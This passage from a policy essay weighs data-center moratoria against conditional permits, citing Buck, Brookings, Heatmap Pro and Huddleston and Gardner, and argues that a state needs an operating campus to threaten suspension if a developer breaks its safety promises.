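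Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, made a related objection in Jacobin, arguing that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth it was meant to stop and would push data centers to places with weaker governance. She would rather regulate AI as a public utility. Her claim about wealth is plausible, because a shortage of new sites raises the value of existing ones. Her claim about relocation is harder to support with the American cases. Project Blue didn't leave its original site, Townsite moved to adjacent land, and xAI put its turbines a mile away. Mississippi's decision not to require a permit does fit Buck's concern about weaker rules, but companies have not yet had much reason to look abroad, though a national pause could give them one.

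#### Oversight and lost investment

Brookings argues that moratoria are useful only if governments use the time to gather data, make projects more transparent and negotiate with companies and residents. Pima County, for example, used its pause to draft rules with measurable noise limits. If a pause expires without new rules, the builder can apply again. Brookings also predicted in July that moratoria would "not slow the national momentum" behind projects already under way. Box Elder County's pause, which came too late to affect Stratos, fits that prediction. Proposals are most likely to fail in their early stages, according to Heatmap Pro, so opponents have a better chance then.

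Huddleston and Gardner object that bans give up tax revenue and the benefits of AI, and compare such bans to banning railroads because trains might raise the price of coal. This argument is strong against permanent bans but weaker against a condition that a developer can meet, because a developer that keeps its promises can still build. The condition still creates some risk for investors, who might choose a state without one even if they trusted the developer.

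AI companies can probably outbid everyone else for the remaining sites and computers, as long as some government is willing to sell. But the threat of denial can work without making construction impossible. It only has to make breaking the promise more expensive than keeping it, and paying more for sites and computers adds to that expense. In the 1,000 MW example, this was realistic for a safety test but not for a long pause.

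Taylor's strategy of stopping new data centers can win concessions from companies that want to build in a state. But a state that turns them all away can't use Case B, because it will have no campus to suspend when a developer later breaks its word. Case B requires the state to let a data center open under a safety condition lenient enough that the developer doesn't build elsewhere.
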